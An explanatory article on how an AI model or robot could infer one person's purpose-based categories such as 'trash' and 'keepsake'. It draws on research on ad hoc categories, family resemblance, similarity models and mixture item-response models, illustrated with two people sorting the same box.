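# How an assistant can learn one person's categories when they depend on intended use

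## What an assistant must learn to sort one person's things

Words like "trash", "keepsake" and "clutter" classify objects by what somebody means to do with them, whereas "mug", "watch" and "cable" classify them by what they are. Psychologists have studied categories based on purpose since the early 1980s. Developers of household robots and software assistants now have to handle them too, because a machine that tidies a room or clears out a folder must apply a word like "trash" the way its user would.

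Suppose Ruth and Daniel each want to clear a cardboard box that holds a ticket stub, a stopped watch, a cracked mug that a daughter made, a chipped supermarket mug, a spare phone cable and a bundle of letters. The things also have the same histories. Each watch belonged to its owner's father, and each stub comes from a concert with an old friend.

Ruth clears her box to make room in a cupboard. She throws out the chipped mug and the cable and keeps the rest. Daniel also wants room in a cupboard, but he keeps the chipped mug because it still holds coffee and the cable because it still works. He keeps the letters too. He throws out his daughter's mug because it leaks, the watch because it would cost more to repair than to replace, and the stub because it is a bit of paper.

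If Ruth had opened the box the week she was moving, she would have sorted it differently again. She would have thrown out the stub because the new apartment is small. She would have kept the cable and the chipped mug for at least a few days, because she would want them once her usual charger and good mugs were packed.

| Object | Ruth, clearing a cupboard | Ruth, moving house | Daniel, clearing a cupboard |
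|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket stub | keep | throw out | throw out |
| Stopped watch | keep | keep | throw out |
| Daughter's cracked mug | keep | keep | throw out |
| Chipped supermarket mug | throw out | keep until the van has gone | keep |
| Spare cable | throw out | keep until the van has gone | keep |
| Letters | keep | keep | keep |

### Why recognizing an object does not settle whether it is trash

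Naming the six objects is easier than sorting them. *EgoAsk* (Hu, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that hears "put my cup back" and recognizes every cup on the table, but does not know which one to pick up or where to put it. It doesn't know who owns each cup, what the user uses it for, or where the user usually stores it. *Embodied Agents Meet Personalization* (Kwon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "object semantics" for the personal meaning that a user gives an object. It covers ownership, preference, membership of a personal collection, and history, as with a graduation gift from a grandmother. Ruth's two mugs differ in this personal meaning, and in a photograph the supermarket mug may well look like the better one.

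Knowing an object's personal history isn't enough to sort it either. Daniel's cracked mug has the same history as Ruth's, but an assistant that knew all of it still wouldn't know that he throws his mug out.

Lawmakers faced the same difficulty in defining "waste". The European Union's *Directive 2008/98/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) defines waste as anything that its holder "discards or intends or is required to discard". The definition mentions no property of the object. The directive also provides for an official list of waste, but a thing's presence on the list does not make it waste in all circumstances.

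According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the interpretation of key provisions of Directive 2008/98/EC on waste*, officials judge what a holder intends from what the holder does, case by case. Neither the material's location nor its market value decides the matter. In one case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a quarry owner who stores leftover stone indefinitely, in case a use turns up, discards it or intends to discard it. The ruling concerned quarries, and the Commission warns that no single factor is conclusive, but the case shows that what people do with a thing can conflict with their own account of it. Personal categories also have a limit, because holders can be required to discard some things. Banned pesticides, for example, are waste whatever their owner wants to do with them.

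### Categories that follow properties and categories that follow goals

"Mug" names a taxonomic category, a group of things that share many properties and have an established name. These properties tend to occur together. *Ad hoc categories* (Barsalou, 1983) gives the example of animals with feathers, which are much more likely to fly and build nests than to swim and have gills. Handles, open tops and a capacity for hot liquid occur together in a similar way, which is why a person or a vision model can learn "mug" by looking at mugs.

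Ruth's keepsakes have no such bundle. A ticket stub, a watch, a leaking mug and some letters look almost nothing alike. They form a goal-derived category, whose members belong together because they serve a goal, in this case remembering people and occasions. An ad hoc category is a goal-derived category that someone makes up on the spot and has not yet established in memory. Barsalou's best-known example is things to take from one's home during a fire, with members as different as children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. In the week of the move, Ruth makes up an ad hoc category that she has no word for and will probably never need to name. It consists of things to leave out until the van has gone, including the chipped mug and the cable.

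Ad hoc categories can become stable with use. Barsalou suggests that "things to sell at a garage sale" may be ad hoc at someone's first sale and well established after several. Some ad hoc categories even acquire their own word, according to the entry on them in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, which gives "food" as an example. Food includes some plants, animals and manufactured things, and everybody uses the category daily, yet it still differs from person to person depending on how they eat. "Trash" and "keepsake" seem to be words of the same type. Because people share these words, an assistant can easily assume that they also share the categories. Ruth and Daniel could talk about "getting rid of the trash" without noticing that they mean different objects.

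It might seem that a sufficiently thorough system could tag every object in advance with all the categories it belongs to. Barsalou's account gives a reason for doubt: one object falls into indefinitely many. An apple is a fruit, a thing to take on a picnic and a thing that could fall on your head. The chipped mug is also a pencil holder, a pot for a small cactus and something to put under a leak. Which of these matters depends on the current goal, and Barsalou thinks it would be highly distracting if they all came to mind whenever someone saw the object. (Members of goal-derived categories also differ in typicality, that is, in how good an example each one is, and this depends heavily on closeness to an ideal, such as zero calories for diet food.)

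Two terms from logic help describe how Ruth and Daniel disagree. The extension of a person's category is the set of items the person applies the word to. On cupboard day, the extension of Ruth's "trash" is the chipped mug and the cable, while Daniel's is the stub, the watch and his daughter's mug, so the two sets don't overlap. The intension is the set of properties that a person says or believes make something a member. Ruth might say that trash is "stuff with no story to it", and Daniel that it is "stuff that doesn't work". Both people keep the letters, Ruth because of who wrote them and Daniel because two of them record a loan. An assistant that saw only the letters stay in both boxes couldn't tell the two owners apart.

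An item is borderline if people disagree about it, or if one person answers differently on different occasions. *Vagueness* (Égré, 2026) gives the example of an elevator, since it is unclear whether it counts as a vehicle. The daughter's mug is borderline because Ruth and Daniel disagree about it, but neither of them hesitates, so an assistant has little doubt left once it knows whose box it has. The ticket stub is harder because Ruth keeps it on one Saturday and might drop it on another, even when she is clearing the same cupboard. Knowing her well would not remove that uncertainty, and there is no correct answer that she or Daniel has missed. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement, in which competent speakers apply a word differently and nobody has made a mistake.

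### Goal, criterion and cutoff

*Revealing Criterial Vagueness in Inconsistencies* (Verheyen, White and Égré, 2019) separates two things that a category word leaves open. The criterion is the property, or mix of properties, by which a person judges whether an item belongs. The cutoff is how much of the criterion the person requires. In the paper's example, three people argue about whether chess and hiking are sports. One thinks a sport needs competition and the features of a game. The other two think it needs physical effort, but disagree about whether hiking takes enough. More generally, Égré writes that people can differ in both the criteria and the cutoff they use for a vague word.

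For words like "trash", the criterion and the cutoff both depend partly on the person's current goal. When Ruth sorts the cupboard on the Saturday, she is choosing what to live with. In the week of the move, she is also choosing what she will need before the van leaves, so she applies a criterion she didn't use on the Saturday, immediate usefulness. The goal doesn't determine the criterion by itself, since Ruth and Daniel both want to make room in a cupboard but judge by different properties. An assistant must therefore work out three things: the goal, the criterion this person uses for that goal, and the cutoff.

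The relation between criterion and cutoff fits on one line. Write *c*(*x*) for how much of the criterion object *x* has, and *t* for the cutoff. The owner keeps *x* when

*c*(*x*) ≥ *t*.

Suppose that Ruth's criterion is how closely an object ties her to somebody, and that it ranks her things in this order: daughter's mug, letters, watch, stub, and then the cable and the supermarket mug, which tie her to nobody. Raising her cutoff removes objects from the bottom of the ranking upward, so a small increase would exclude the stub and a larger one would exclude the watch as well. Daniel's sorting requires a different ranking, because it keeps the cable and drops the daughter's mug, which no cutoff on Ruth's ranking can do. In Ruth's own two columns of the table, a higher cutoff alone could explain the loss of the stub during the move, but not the return of the cable, because any cutoff that lets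 in the cable also lets in the stub.

A mistake about each of the three causes a different kind of trouble. For example, suppose that on the Saturday of the cupboard, Ruth's brother has asked for anything of their father's that she doesn't want. The assistant should leave the watch in the box.

If the assistant mistakes the goal and acts as if Ruth were collecting things for a garage sale, it puts a price tag on the watch, since old watches sell even when they don't run. If it has the right goal but sorts by usefulness, it has no reason to find out whose watch this was. It recycles the watch because the watch doesn't run, and it throws away the daughter's mug for a similar reason. Finally, the assistant may have the right goal and criterion but set the cutoff too high. It has the father's name on record but treats the tie as real but too weak to count, so it sends the watch to the brother's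 house.

The brother will presumably hand it back. The buyer at the garage sale might, if Ruth can find them. The recycler won't.

Ruth could make the same complaint, "Not the watch!", in all three cases, but each needs a different repair. A system that recorded "Ruth keeps watches" would fix none of them, because it would replace a goal-derived category with a taxonomic one.

### What the assistant has to go on, and what it must produce

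The evidence comes in several forms, and each form says more about some of the unknowns than about others.

Past sorting is often the most plentiful evidence. In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) give their system a user's earlier arrangements of the same room, along with whatever is already in place in the current scene. Earlier arrangements show which things the person grouped together, but not the goal they had at the time. An assistant that learned only from Ruth's moving week might conclude that she especially values supermarket mugs. Current arrangements can also mislead, because a thing may be where it is by accident. The criterion behind an arrangement can also be hard for an outsider to guess. Collin and Ayub mention people who organize by visibility because they are likely to forget what they can't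 see.

A user can also volunteer a few examples. *TidyBot* (Wu, Antonova and colleagues, 2023) describes a method in which a language model receives a handful of one person's placements, summarizes them as a general rule, such as one about light-colored clothes, and uses the rule to place new objects. But a handful of examples fits many rules. If Ruth holds up the daughter's mug and the letters and says "keep things like these", she could mean things from people she loves, handmade things, or old things.

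Answers to questions can narrow this down. Hu and colleagues built a system that watches through the user's smart glasses and asks about an object while the user is handling it, such as a cup while the user is pouring coffee. They recommend that such a system check whether an answer describes a single occasion or a lasting habit, and that it let the user correct or undo what it has stored. For the box, that check largely involves finding out the user's goal, because "keep the cable" means something different in the week of the move than on a quiet Saturday.

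Stated rules are the most direct evidence of the criterion. "I keep anything from family" helps, but it doesn't settle whether a printed Christmas card from a cousin counts. Corrections come last, after the assistant has acted or proposed something, and as the watch example shows, a correction can establish that something went wrong without establishing what.

The assistant has to use all this to decide what to do with each object and how confident it is in that decision. Collin and Ayub's system, which places objects on furniture and shelves, assigns each object a surface or the explicit outcome "unplaced" and reports how clear the choice was. "Unplaced" means that the object has no place in the arrangement this user wants, not that there is too little evidence to decide. In Ruth's case, the watch stays in the box because she wants it there, while the stub might stay only because the assistant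 can't tell. If the assistant records both the same way, it will later draw the wrong conclusion from them.

An assistant that has just met an owner can be much more confident about some objects than others. Suppose the goal is to clear a cupboard, and every owner judges either by ties, as Ruth does, or by use, as Daniel does. The assistant puts the chance of "ties" at 70 percent. The letters stay either way, so it can be sure of them. The daughter's mug stays only if the owner judges by ties, so the assistant is 70 percent confident that it stays. The stub stays only if the owner judges by ties and also has a lenient cutoff. If the chance of leniency is one half, the chance that the stub stays is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35 percent, so the assistant's best guess is that the stub is trash, with 65 percent confidence.

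Whether 65 percent is enough to act on depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as it does when an AI agent deletes files. This is separate from Ruth's own cutoff. A ticket stub takes up hardly any room and nobody can replace it, so the assistant would do better to leave it in the box for now. For a chipped supermarket mug, 65 percent might be enough.

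## How purpose decides what belongs in a category

A definition would be the most direct way to teach an assistant what "keepsake" means, but few words can be strictly defined. A strict definition lists necessary and sufficient conditions, so a thing belongs to the category exactly when it meets all of them. "Orphan" works this way, since it means a child whose parents have died. *Word Meanings* (Anderson and Nagy, 1989) reviews the case against the "standard model", the view that words in general work like this, and concludes that scholars agreed in rejecting it but not on what should replace it.

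One difficulty with strict definitions is that they leave out useful clues. Flying can't be part of the definition of "bird", since some birds don't fly and plenty of other things do. But it is among the first things people mention when they describe birds, and it is a good clue that something overhead is a bird.

"Keepsake" has a different difficulty. Ruth and Daniel could both accept "something you keep for the memories" as a decent definition without agreeing about a single mug. Their disagreement is compatible with the word having a fixed meaning. Anderson and Nagy describe a defense of fixed meanings by the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird. He held that a word keeps the same sense every time people use it, apart from truly ambiguous words such as "bank", and that only the things it picks out change. Perhaps "trash" has one sense too, but an assistant would still have to work out which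 things it picks out in this house today, and the definition gives it almost no help.

### Family resemblance

The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested in 1953 that the things a word applies to need not all have something in common. They may instead resemble one another as family members do. For example, one item might have features A and B, the next B and C, and another C and D, so each shares a feature with a neighbor even though all three share none.

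In *Family Resemblances*, Rosch and Mervis (1975) turned this idea into a score and tested whether it predicted typicality. They took six common categories (furniture, vehicles, fruit, weapons, vegetables and clothing) and chose twenty members of each, ranging from obvious ones like "chair" to doubtful ones like "telephone", which came last in furniture. Then 400 students listed the items' attributes, with twenty students describing each item and a minute and a half allowed for each. Two judges removed attributes that were plainly false. If an attribute listed for one item was plainly true of another, they added it to the other item's list too.

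The scoring is simple. Each attribute *a* gets a weight *n*(*a*), the number of the twenty members that have it. An item's family resemblance is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

*F*(*x*) = Σ *n*(*a*), over all the attributes *a* of item *x*.

If fifteen of the twenty vehicles have wheels, for example, every wheeled vehicle gets fifteen points for its wheels. A vehicle gets one point for an attribute that no other vehicle has.

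Wittgenstein's suggestion held up well. In four of the six categories, only one attribute was true of all twenty members, and in the other two there was none. Even the shared attributes did little to distinguish a category, since "you eat it" is true of every fruit and also of bread. The students insisted that there must be many common attributes, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis explain that people who hear "vehicle" may think of typical examples like cars and trucks, which do have many attributes in common, and overlook less typical ones like elevators. The five most typical vehicles shared 36 attributes, while the five least typical shared two. For fruit, the numbers were 16 and zero.

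The score also predicted typicality. Other students had already rated how well each item fitted their idea of the category, and the rank correlation between the scores and these ratings was between 0.84 and 0.94 in every category. (A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the items in the same order.) A version of the score that used the logarithm of each weight did about as well, so the result doesn't depend much on how the points are counted.

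These are correlations, and the students had known about fruit and furniture all their lives, so Rosch and Mervis also made up categories of letter strings. People found the strings that shared the most letters with the rest of their category easier to learn, identified them faster, and rated them as more typical. With everyday categories, people asked to list birds name the typical ones first. They are also quicker to confirm that a robin is a bird than that a penguin is, and more willing to assume that what is true of robins is true of other birds.

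An assistant might not be able to learn which things Ruth counts as keepsakes by computing their family resemblance, because the attributes that matter can be personal to her. Rosch and Mervis told the students in their experiment not to write down "father" if bicycles happened to remind them of their father. That was sensible, because the experiment was about what people in general know about bicycles. But "father" is the attribute that makes the watch in Ruth's box a keepsake.

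Suppose that someone follows those instructions and describes the four things Ruth kept when she cleared her cupboard.

| Keepsake | Attributes listed | Family resemblance |
|---|---|---|
| Letters | paper, flat, handwritten | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| Ticket stub | paper, flat, printed | 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 |
| Stopped watch | metal, has a dial, has a strap | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |
| Daughter's mug | ceramic, has a handle, is cracked | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

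The stub scores higher as a keepsake than the mug, although Ruth ranked the mug first of the four and the stub last. Worse, a supermarket receipt would score five because it is also paper, flat and printed, so an assistant that relied on the score would save it ahead of the mug.

Adding "reminds Ruth of someone" to the list, against the instructions, improves the scores but doesn't fix them. All four keepsakes have this attribute, so each gains four points. The mug now has seven points and the receipt still has five, but the stub has nine. The score depends on how many members share an attribute, not on how much of it each one has or whether it is the reason for the category.

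### The same vessel with coffee or mashed potatoes

Purpose can change what people call a thing even when the members of the category look alike. In the early 1970s, the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cup-like vessels, some much wider for their depth than others, and asked what each one was. As the vessels got wider, people gradually switched from "cup" to "bowl". Labov then asked them to name the same drawings again, but told them to imagine the vessel with coffee in it, full of mashed potatoes on a dinner table, or on a shelf with cut flowers in it. When they imagined food in it, people switched to "bowl" at narrower widths. *Sémantique distributionnelle*, a set of course notes from Université Sorbonne Nouvelle, reproduces his graphs of both effects.

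Labov wrote a definition of "cup" that includes this effect. Let *r* be how far the vessel's ratio of width to depth is from 1. Up to some tolerance *r*ᵦ, everyone says "cup". Beyond a larger limit *r*ₜ, nobody does. In between, the probability that someone says "cup" falls in a straight line:

*P*("cup") = (*r*ₜ − *r*) / (*r*ₜ − *r*ᵦ).

The tolerance *r*ᵦ is the sum of amounts contributed by the vessel's other features, which include its uses as well as its parts. In an example with invented numbers, a handle contributes 0.4, being for hot drinks contributes 0.3, and the outer limit is 1.2. A vessel with a handle that is 1.8 times as wide as it is deep has *r* = 0.8. If nobody mentions what it is for, the chance that someone calls it a cup is 0.4/0.8, or 50 percent. If it is for coffee, the tolerance rises to 0.7 and the chance becomes 0.4/0.5, or 80 percent.

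In this definition, shape largely determines what belongs in the category, and purpose decides the borderline cases. Keepsakes depend on purpose even more because they have no shape in common.

Something similar happens with words alone. Anderson and Nagy describe a 1975 experiment in which people read either that nurses have to be licensed or that nurses can be beautiful. Later, "doctor" was a better reminder of the first sentence, and "actress" of the second. The readers presumably already knew that nurses are health workers and that many are women, but each sentence made one of those facts more prominent.

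### Categories made up for the occasion

Rosch and Mervis had studied categories that everyone learns as a child. In 1983, Lawrence Barsalou compared common categories, such as fruit and furniture, with ad hoc categories that people have only just thought of, such as things to sell at a garage sale.

He found that ad hoc categories are much less established in memory. People are less familiar with the concept, think of its members less readily, and hardly think of the category at all when they see a member. A chair makes people think of furniture, but very few think of garage sales. People who see only a list of members often can't say what connects the items until they hear about a situation that supplies the goal. An assistant that saw Ruth put the cable next to the chipped mug would have the same trouble if it didn't know that she was moving.

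But people distinguished good examples from poor ones just as clearly in ad hoc categories as in common ones. This would be surprising if typicality came from long experience with a category, because people have no long experience with one they have just made up. Barsalou proposed that people rank the items on the spot by comparing each with something, though this leaves open what they compare it with.

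His 1985 experiments tested three possible answers. The first was central tendency, the average of the category, which the family resemblance score measures. The second was the ideal, the property a member should have as much of as possible to serve the category's goal. The third was frequency of instantiation, how often people come across the item *as a member of that category*. This differs from familiarity, since Ruth sees mugs every day but rarely as keepsakes.

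Barsalou collected ratings of how typical each member was of its category, for both taxonomic and goal-derived categories. He measured central tendency by how similar an item was to the other members, and the ideal by how much of a property related to the category's goal the item had. People also estimated how often they encountered the item as a member of the category, and how familiar it was in general. These measures tend to be correlated, so he calculated how well each predicted typicality with the others held constant.

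| Possible determinant | Taxonomic categories | Goal-derived categories |
|---|---|---|
| Central tendency | predicted typicality | did not predict it |
| Closeness to the ideal | predicted typicality | predicted typicality |
| Frequency of instantiation | predicted typicality | predicted typicality |
| General familiarity | did not predict it | did not predict it |

The central tendency row matters most for keepsakes. Resembling the other members made something a better example of a fruit, but not a better example of a food to eat on a diet. Hardly any food reaches the ideal of zero calories, so the average diet food is far from it. Celery is a very good example of the category because it is unusually close to that ideal.

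The ideals row is more surprising, because it shows purpose at work in categories that are supposed to depend on shared properties. The best vegetables were the ones that most resembled other vegetables, but being nutritious helped as well. (Which ideal people use can also depend on who they are. Tree experts, for instance, consider a tree less typical if it is weedy.)

Ratings like these can't show what causes what, so Barsalou's second experiment used invented categories of people who differed in habits, such as how often they jogged. When the category was called "physical education teachers", participants judged the people who jogged most often to be the most typical. When the name instead described programmers in some computer language, which had nothing to do with jogging, they judged those closest to the average to be the most typical. Changing the name was enough to change the standard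 participants compared each person with. Barsalou took this as evidence that people build an ordering to suit the context rather than look up a fixed one in memory.

Some later evidence points the other way. ShinWoo Kim and Gregory Murphy reported in 2011 that asking people to adopt a different perspective changed what they considered ideal but not their typicality judgments. Familiar categories seem to resist change somewhat. It is less obvious why a category like "things to leave out until the van has gone" would do so, since it has no history and its members have little in common.

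### Goals change which things seem alike

Ruth has two sorts of goal. She always likes to hold on to family things, and in one particular week she also has to get out of her apartment. *Goal-Derived Categories* (Ratneshwar, Barsalou and colleagues, 2001) separated the two in a study of food. Health was a personal goal, which matters more to some people than to others whatever the situation. Convenience was a situational goal, which depends on the circumstances. Participants judged how similar pairs of foods were, and the pairs also varied in how alike the foods looked.

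Both sorts of goal affected the judgments, and they worked together. Two foods seemed more alike than they otherwise would if both suited a goal that was on someone's mind, and less alike if only one was ideal for it. Goals increased perceived similarity most when the foods looked different, and reduced it most when they looked the same.

In Ruth's box, the watch and the daughter's mug are both ideal keepsakes, though they look nothing alike. The other mug looks very much like the daughter's but isn't an ideal keepsake. If the results carry over from food, an assistant that compares appearances will disagree with Ruth most about these pairs. The results may not carry over completely, since Ratneshwar and colleagues asked people how similar things were and did not ask them to sort anything.

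### A formula for similarity that depends on purpose

The psychologist Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model offers a way to write this down. It is an exemplar model, which means that it stores individual examples of each category and compares a new item with all of them. A prototype model, by contrast, stores one summary of the category, usually the average. In Nosofsky's model the similarity between items *x* and *y* is

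*s*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−*c* × Σ *w*ₖ |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ|).

Each *k* is a dimension on which items can differ, such as size or usefulness, and |*x*ₖ − *y*ₖ| is how far apart the two items are on it. The weight *w*ₖ is how much attention that dimension gets, and the weights add up to 1. The constant *c*, which is unrelated to the criterion *c*(*x*), sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. Two items that match on every dimension with nonzero weight have a similarity of 1, and their similarity falls toward 0 as they move apart.

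Purpose affects category membership through the weights. Suppose Ruth compares her two mugs on usefulness and on attachment, meaning how closely a thing ties her to somebody. For simplicity, usefulness here means usefulness for holding pencils, so the leak in her daughter's mug doesn't matter and the mugs are equally useful. On attachment, the daughter's mug has 0.85 and the supermarket mug has zero. In this example, *c* is 3.

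If Ruth needs something for her pencils, attachment gets little weight, say 0.1. The similarity of the mugs is then exp(−3 × 0.1 × 0.85), or about 0.77, so either will do. If she is choosing keepsakes, attachment might get a weight of 0.9, which lowers the similarity to exp(−3 × 0.9 × 0.85), or about 0.10, although neither mug has changed.

By contrast, the father's watch might score 0.75 for attachment, close to the daughter's mug, but zero for holding pencils, for which both mugs score 0.8.

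| Pair | Choosing a pencil holder (attachment weight 0.1) | Choosing keepsakes (attachment weight 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter's mug and supermarket mug | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| Daughter's mug and father's watch | 0.11 | 0.60 |

Ratneshwar and colleagues found that a change of goal leads people to group foods that look different and separate foods that look the same.

The model classifies a new item by adding up its similarity to the stored examples of each category and comparing the totals. Suppose an assistant has seen Ruth keep her daughter's mug and throw out the supermarket mug, and must now predict whether she will keep the watch. With a weight of 0.9 on attachment, the watch's similarity is 0.60 to the mug she kept and 0.10 to the mug she threw out, so the model gives an 85 percent chance that she keeps it. With a weight of 0.1, the similarities are 0.11 and 0.09, and the chance is 55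 percent. The assistant has seen the same two examples in both cases, but it learns almost nothing from them if the weights are wrong.

### Why averaging past keepsakes goes wrong

Many learning systems summarize a category by the average of its known members, which works well for mugs but can fail at two points for keepsakes.

The family resemblance score fails for keepsakes, which share an ideal but don't look alike. If the system averages what its camera sees, the things closest to that average may not be keepsakes.

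The other failure can occur even if the assistant knows how attached Ruth is to each object. Suppose her four keepsakes have attachments of 0.85 (the mug), 0.80 (the letters), 0.75 (the watch) and 0.50 (the stub). Their average is 0.725, and the assistant keeps anything within 0.225 of it, which is just enough to include all four. Then it finds a postcard with an attachment of 0.55 and her daughter's first shoes, with an attachment of 1. It keeps the postcard, which is 0.175 from the average, but throws away the shoes, which are 0.275 from it, even though Ruth is more attached to the shoes than to any of the four keepsakes.

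A rule with a cutoff, like Ruth's, doesn't have this problem, because it has no upper limit and more attachment is always better.

### Can a model learn an ideal from examples?

Defenders of prototype and exemplar models have a good reply to this. A model can include attachment as a dimension, give it most of the weight, and compare each new item with the trash as well as the keepsakes. The shoes are some way from the average keepsake but much further from trash like the supermarket mug, so the model classifies them as keepsakes. On this view, judging by an ideal is the same as judging by similarity when one dimension has nearly all the weight and the model also compares items with the alternative categories.

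*How Goals Shape Category Acquisition* (Davis and Love, 2008) describes how ordinary learning could produce an ideal. The model stores a center for each category, which for diet food and other food starts at the average number of calories in each. The two categories overlap, so the model sometimes mistakes another food for diet food because it is near the diet center. The model then moves the diet center away from that food, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. After enough mistakes, the diet center is at fewer calories than the average diet food contains, and celery has become a more typical diet food.

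They tested this on 188 students, using four categories of blue rectangles that varied in height and in the position of a short line along the base. Some students chose only between categories that differed in height, and others only between categories that differed in the position of the line. A third group alternated between these two kinds of choice, and a fourth chose freely among all four categories. After each answer, everyone found out whether it was right. Then the students adjusted a rectangle on the screen until it looked like the average member of each category.

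On the dimension they had used to tell the categories apart, the students got the averages wrong in the predicted direction. The true averages were 6 millimeters apart, and the students' rectangles were 1.7 millimeters too far from the competing category. They also rated the more extreme rectangles as more typical. On the dimension they hadn't needed, their rectangles were 0.7 millimeters too close to the competing category. The model didn't predict this error, and Davis and Love suggest it comes from a general habit of remembering sizes as closer to the overall average than they were.

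Surprisingly, the category of blue rectangles developed something like an ideal even though blue rectangles serve no purpose. If a category's center depends on what people contrast it with, an assistant should record what Ruth was choosing between as well as what she chose. It could learn something different about the same watch from "keep or throw out" than from "keep or give to my brother."

Davis and Love call their explanation partial, and it does leave a good deal unexplained. The model can only put weight on dimensions that somebody has given it. Height was there on the screen for the students to see, whereas attachment isn't visible in a watch. Unless an assistant has some way of finding out whose watch it was, no amount of reweighting will help. (Whether language models already carry enough of this sort of knowledge is a question about machine learning.)

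Letting the weights vary also risks explaining too much, because someone can then find a set that fits almost any sorting after the fact. If Ruth keeps the cable, they can say usefulness had a high weight that day. To predict what she will keep next week, the assistant needs to work out the weights from her goal before she has sorted anything, and the similarity formula doesn't include that step.

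The hardest thing to explain is how quickly people form these categories. The students saw up to 200 rectangles and heard the right answer every time, but Barsalou's participants could rank things to sell at a garage sale with no training. His 1991 explanation starts with the plan rather than with examples. Someone planning a trip already knows that it involves a destination, transport and things to pack. They fill in each of these by adding constraints, which a thing must meet, and optimizations, which it should meet as far as possible. For example, a destination might have to be reachable by train, preferably with as few changes as possible. The category is whatever satisfies this description, and the optimization defines the ideal.

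This is only an outline, and it doesn't cover how people come up with the right constraints so quickly. But it would explain how Ruth could sort her box for a move even if she had never moved before.

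## Why people disagree: different criteria and different cutoffs

Ruth and Daniel both cleared a box to make room in a cupboard, but they still disagreed about five of the six objects. An assistant with many users will often meet disagreements like this, and often its only evidence will be what each person kept. In *Inferring choice criteria with mixture IRT models*, Verheyen, Voorspoels and Storms (2015) inferred people's criteria and cutoffs from choices like these. Their categories included Barsalou's example of things to rescue from a burning house.

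### The pattern that a shared criterion leaves

Suppose four people all choose what to save from a fire by sentimental value, and all rank pictures highest, then letters, then a phone, then car keys. They differ only in how much sentimental value an object needs before they will save it. In the table, 1 means the person saves the object and 0 means the person leaves it.

| | Car keys | Phone | Letters | Pictures |
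|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Carla | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dev | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each row has all its zeros on the left and all its ones on the right, which psychologists call a Guttman pattern. A stricter cutoff only moves the first 1 to the right. Of the 16 possible ways to answer about four objects, a shared ranking allows only five (the four above, plus saving nothing). For twenty objects, it allows 21 patterns out of more than a million.

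All four people save the pictures, three save the letters, two save the phone and one saves the keys, so counting the choices ranks the objects by sentimental value, even if nobody knew the ranking beforehand. This works only because the cutoffs differ. If all four people had saved only the pictures and the letters, we couldn't tell from the count which of the two they valued more.

Suppose Eli saves the car keys and phone but leaves the letters and pictures. His row is 1, 1, 0, 0, which no cutoff on this ranking can produce. Like Daniel, he must be using a different ranking, perhaps based on what he will need the next morning.

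### The model, term by term

Real answers are rarely this neat. Ben might forget the letters, or Carla might hesitate over the phone and leave it. Verheyen and colleagues therefore use a formula that gives a probability for each choice:

P(person i selects object o) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_g(β_go − θ_i))).

This is a mixture item-response model. Item-response models come from educational testing, where they estimate how hard the questions are and how able the students are from only the right and wrong answers. "Mixture" means the people fall into several groups, and nobody knows in advance who is in which.

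β_go measures how well object o meets the criterion of group g. Each group has its own β values, so letters can score high for one group and low for another. θ_i is person i's cutoff on the same scale, and a person with a high cutoff selects few things.

The margin by which the object clears the cutoff is its position minus the cutoff. If the margin is zero, the exponential equals 1 and the probability is one half. Verheyen and Storms, in *Qualitative and Quantitative Individual Differences in Semantic Categorization*, describe this as a decision that can go either way.

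The steepness α_g measures how closely the group's choices follow that margin. If α is 1.5, a person has an 82 percent chance of selecting an object one unit above the cutoff and an 18 percent chance of selecting one a unit below. The chance for the higher object is 62 percent if α is 0.5 and over 99 percent if α is 5. As α grows, the model approaches the rule that an owner keeps *x* when *c*(*x*) ≥ *t*, with β in place of *c*(*x*) and θ in place of *t*.

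Rewriting the formula in log odds shows why differences in cutoff and differences in criterion leave different traces:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = α_g β_go − α_g θ_i.

Within a group, one term depends on the object and the other on the person, so if Carla is more lenient than Ben, she is more lenient by the same amount for every object. Eli is more likely than Ben to save the phone but less likely to save the letters, so a single number for leniency can't describe how they differ.

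People who label data for AI systems also differ in both criteria and cutoffs. Öhman, Koufakou and Diegoli (2026), in *The Structure of Disagreement in Emotion Annotation*, analyzed how 82 people labeled the emotions in short texts. Some applied more labels than others to the same texts, which resembles a lower cutoff. They also differed in how they separated particular neighboring emotions, which is closer to a difference in criterion. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) proposes a general check that uses a statistical model to divide disagreement into a part due to the items, a part due to the labelers' stable tendencies, and a remainder. This helps show whether the labelers are judging the same thing or interpreting the task differently.

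### What 254 students chose

In the 2015 study, 254 students went through lists of 20 or 25 objects for ten goal-derived categories and picked those they thought belonged. The instructions stressed that there were no right or wrong answers. Verheyen and colleagues then fitted versions of the model with one through five groups to each category.

They chose between these versions with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that balances how well a model fits against how many parameters it has. For a list of 20 objects, one more group adds 23 parameters: 20 object positions, a steepness, an average cutoff and the size of the group. A few eccentric people therefore usually aren't enough to justify a separate group.

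| Number of groups | Categories |
|---|---|
| One | things used to bake an apple pie; things to take to the beach; what makes someone win an election; gardening tools |
| Two | things to rescue from a burning house; things to put in a car; things not to eat or drink on a diet; ways to travel between Brussels and London; hunting weapons |
| Three | wedding gifts |

Different cutoffs were enough to explain the disagreements in the one-group categories. But the students disagreed little about the apple pie. All but one chose the baking tin, and most of the other objects were also popular, so a second criterion would have been hard to detect.

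For the burning house, the larger group more often chose letters, pictures and heirlooms, and the smaller group more often chose clothing, car keys and a cell phone. To find out what each group was judging by, Verheyen and colleagues used data from other students. Twenty-five had listed the qualities that members of each category should ideally have, and 216 had rated how much of each quality the objects had. The objects' positions for the larger group followed their ratings for "important" and "valuable", while their positions for the smaller group followed their ratings for "necessary". Barsalou had found that people judge goal-derived categories by closeness to an ideal, and here the two groups had different ideals for the same category.

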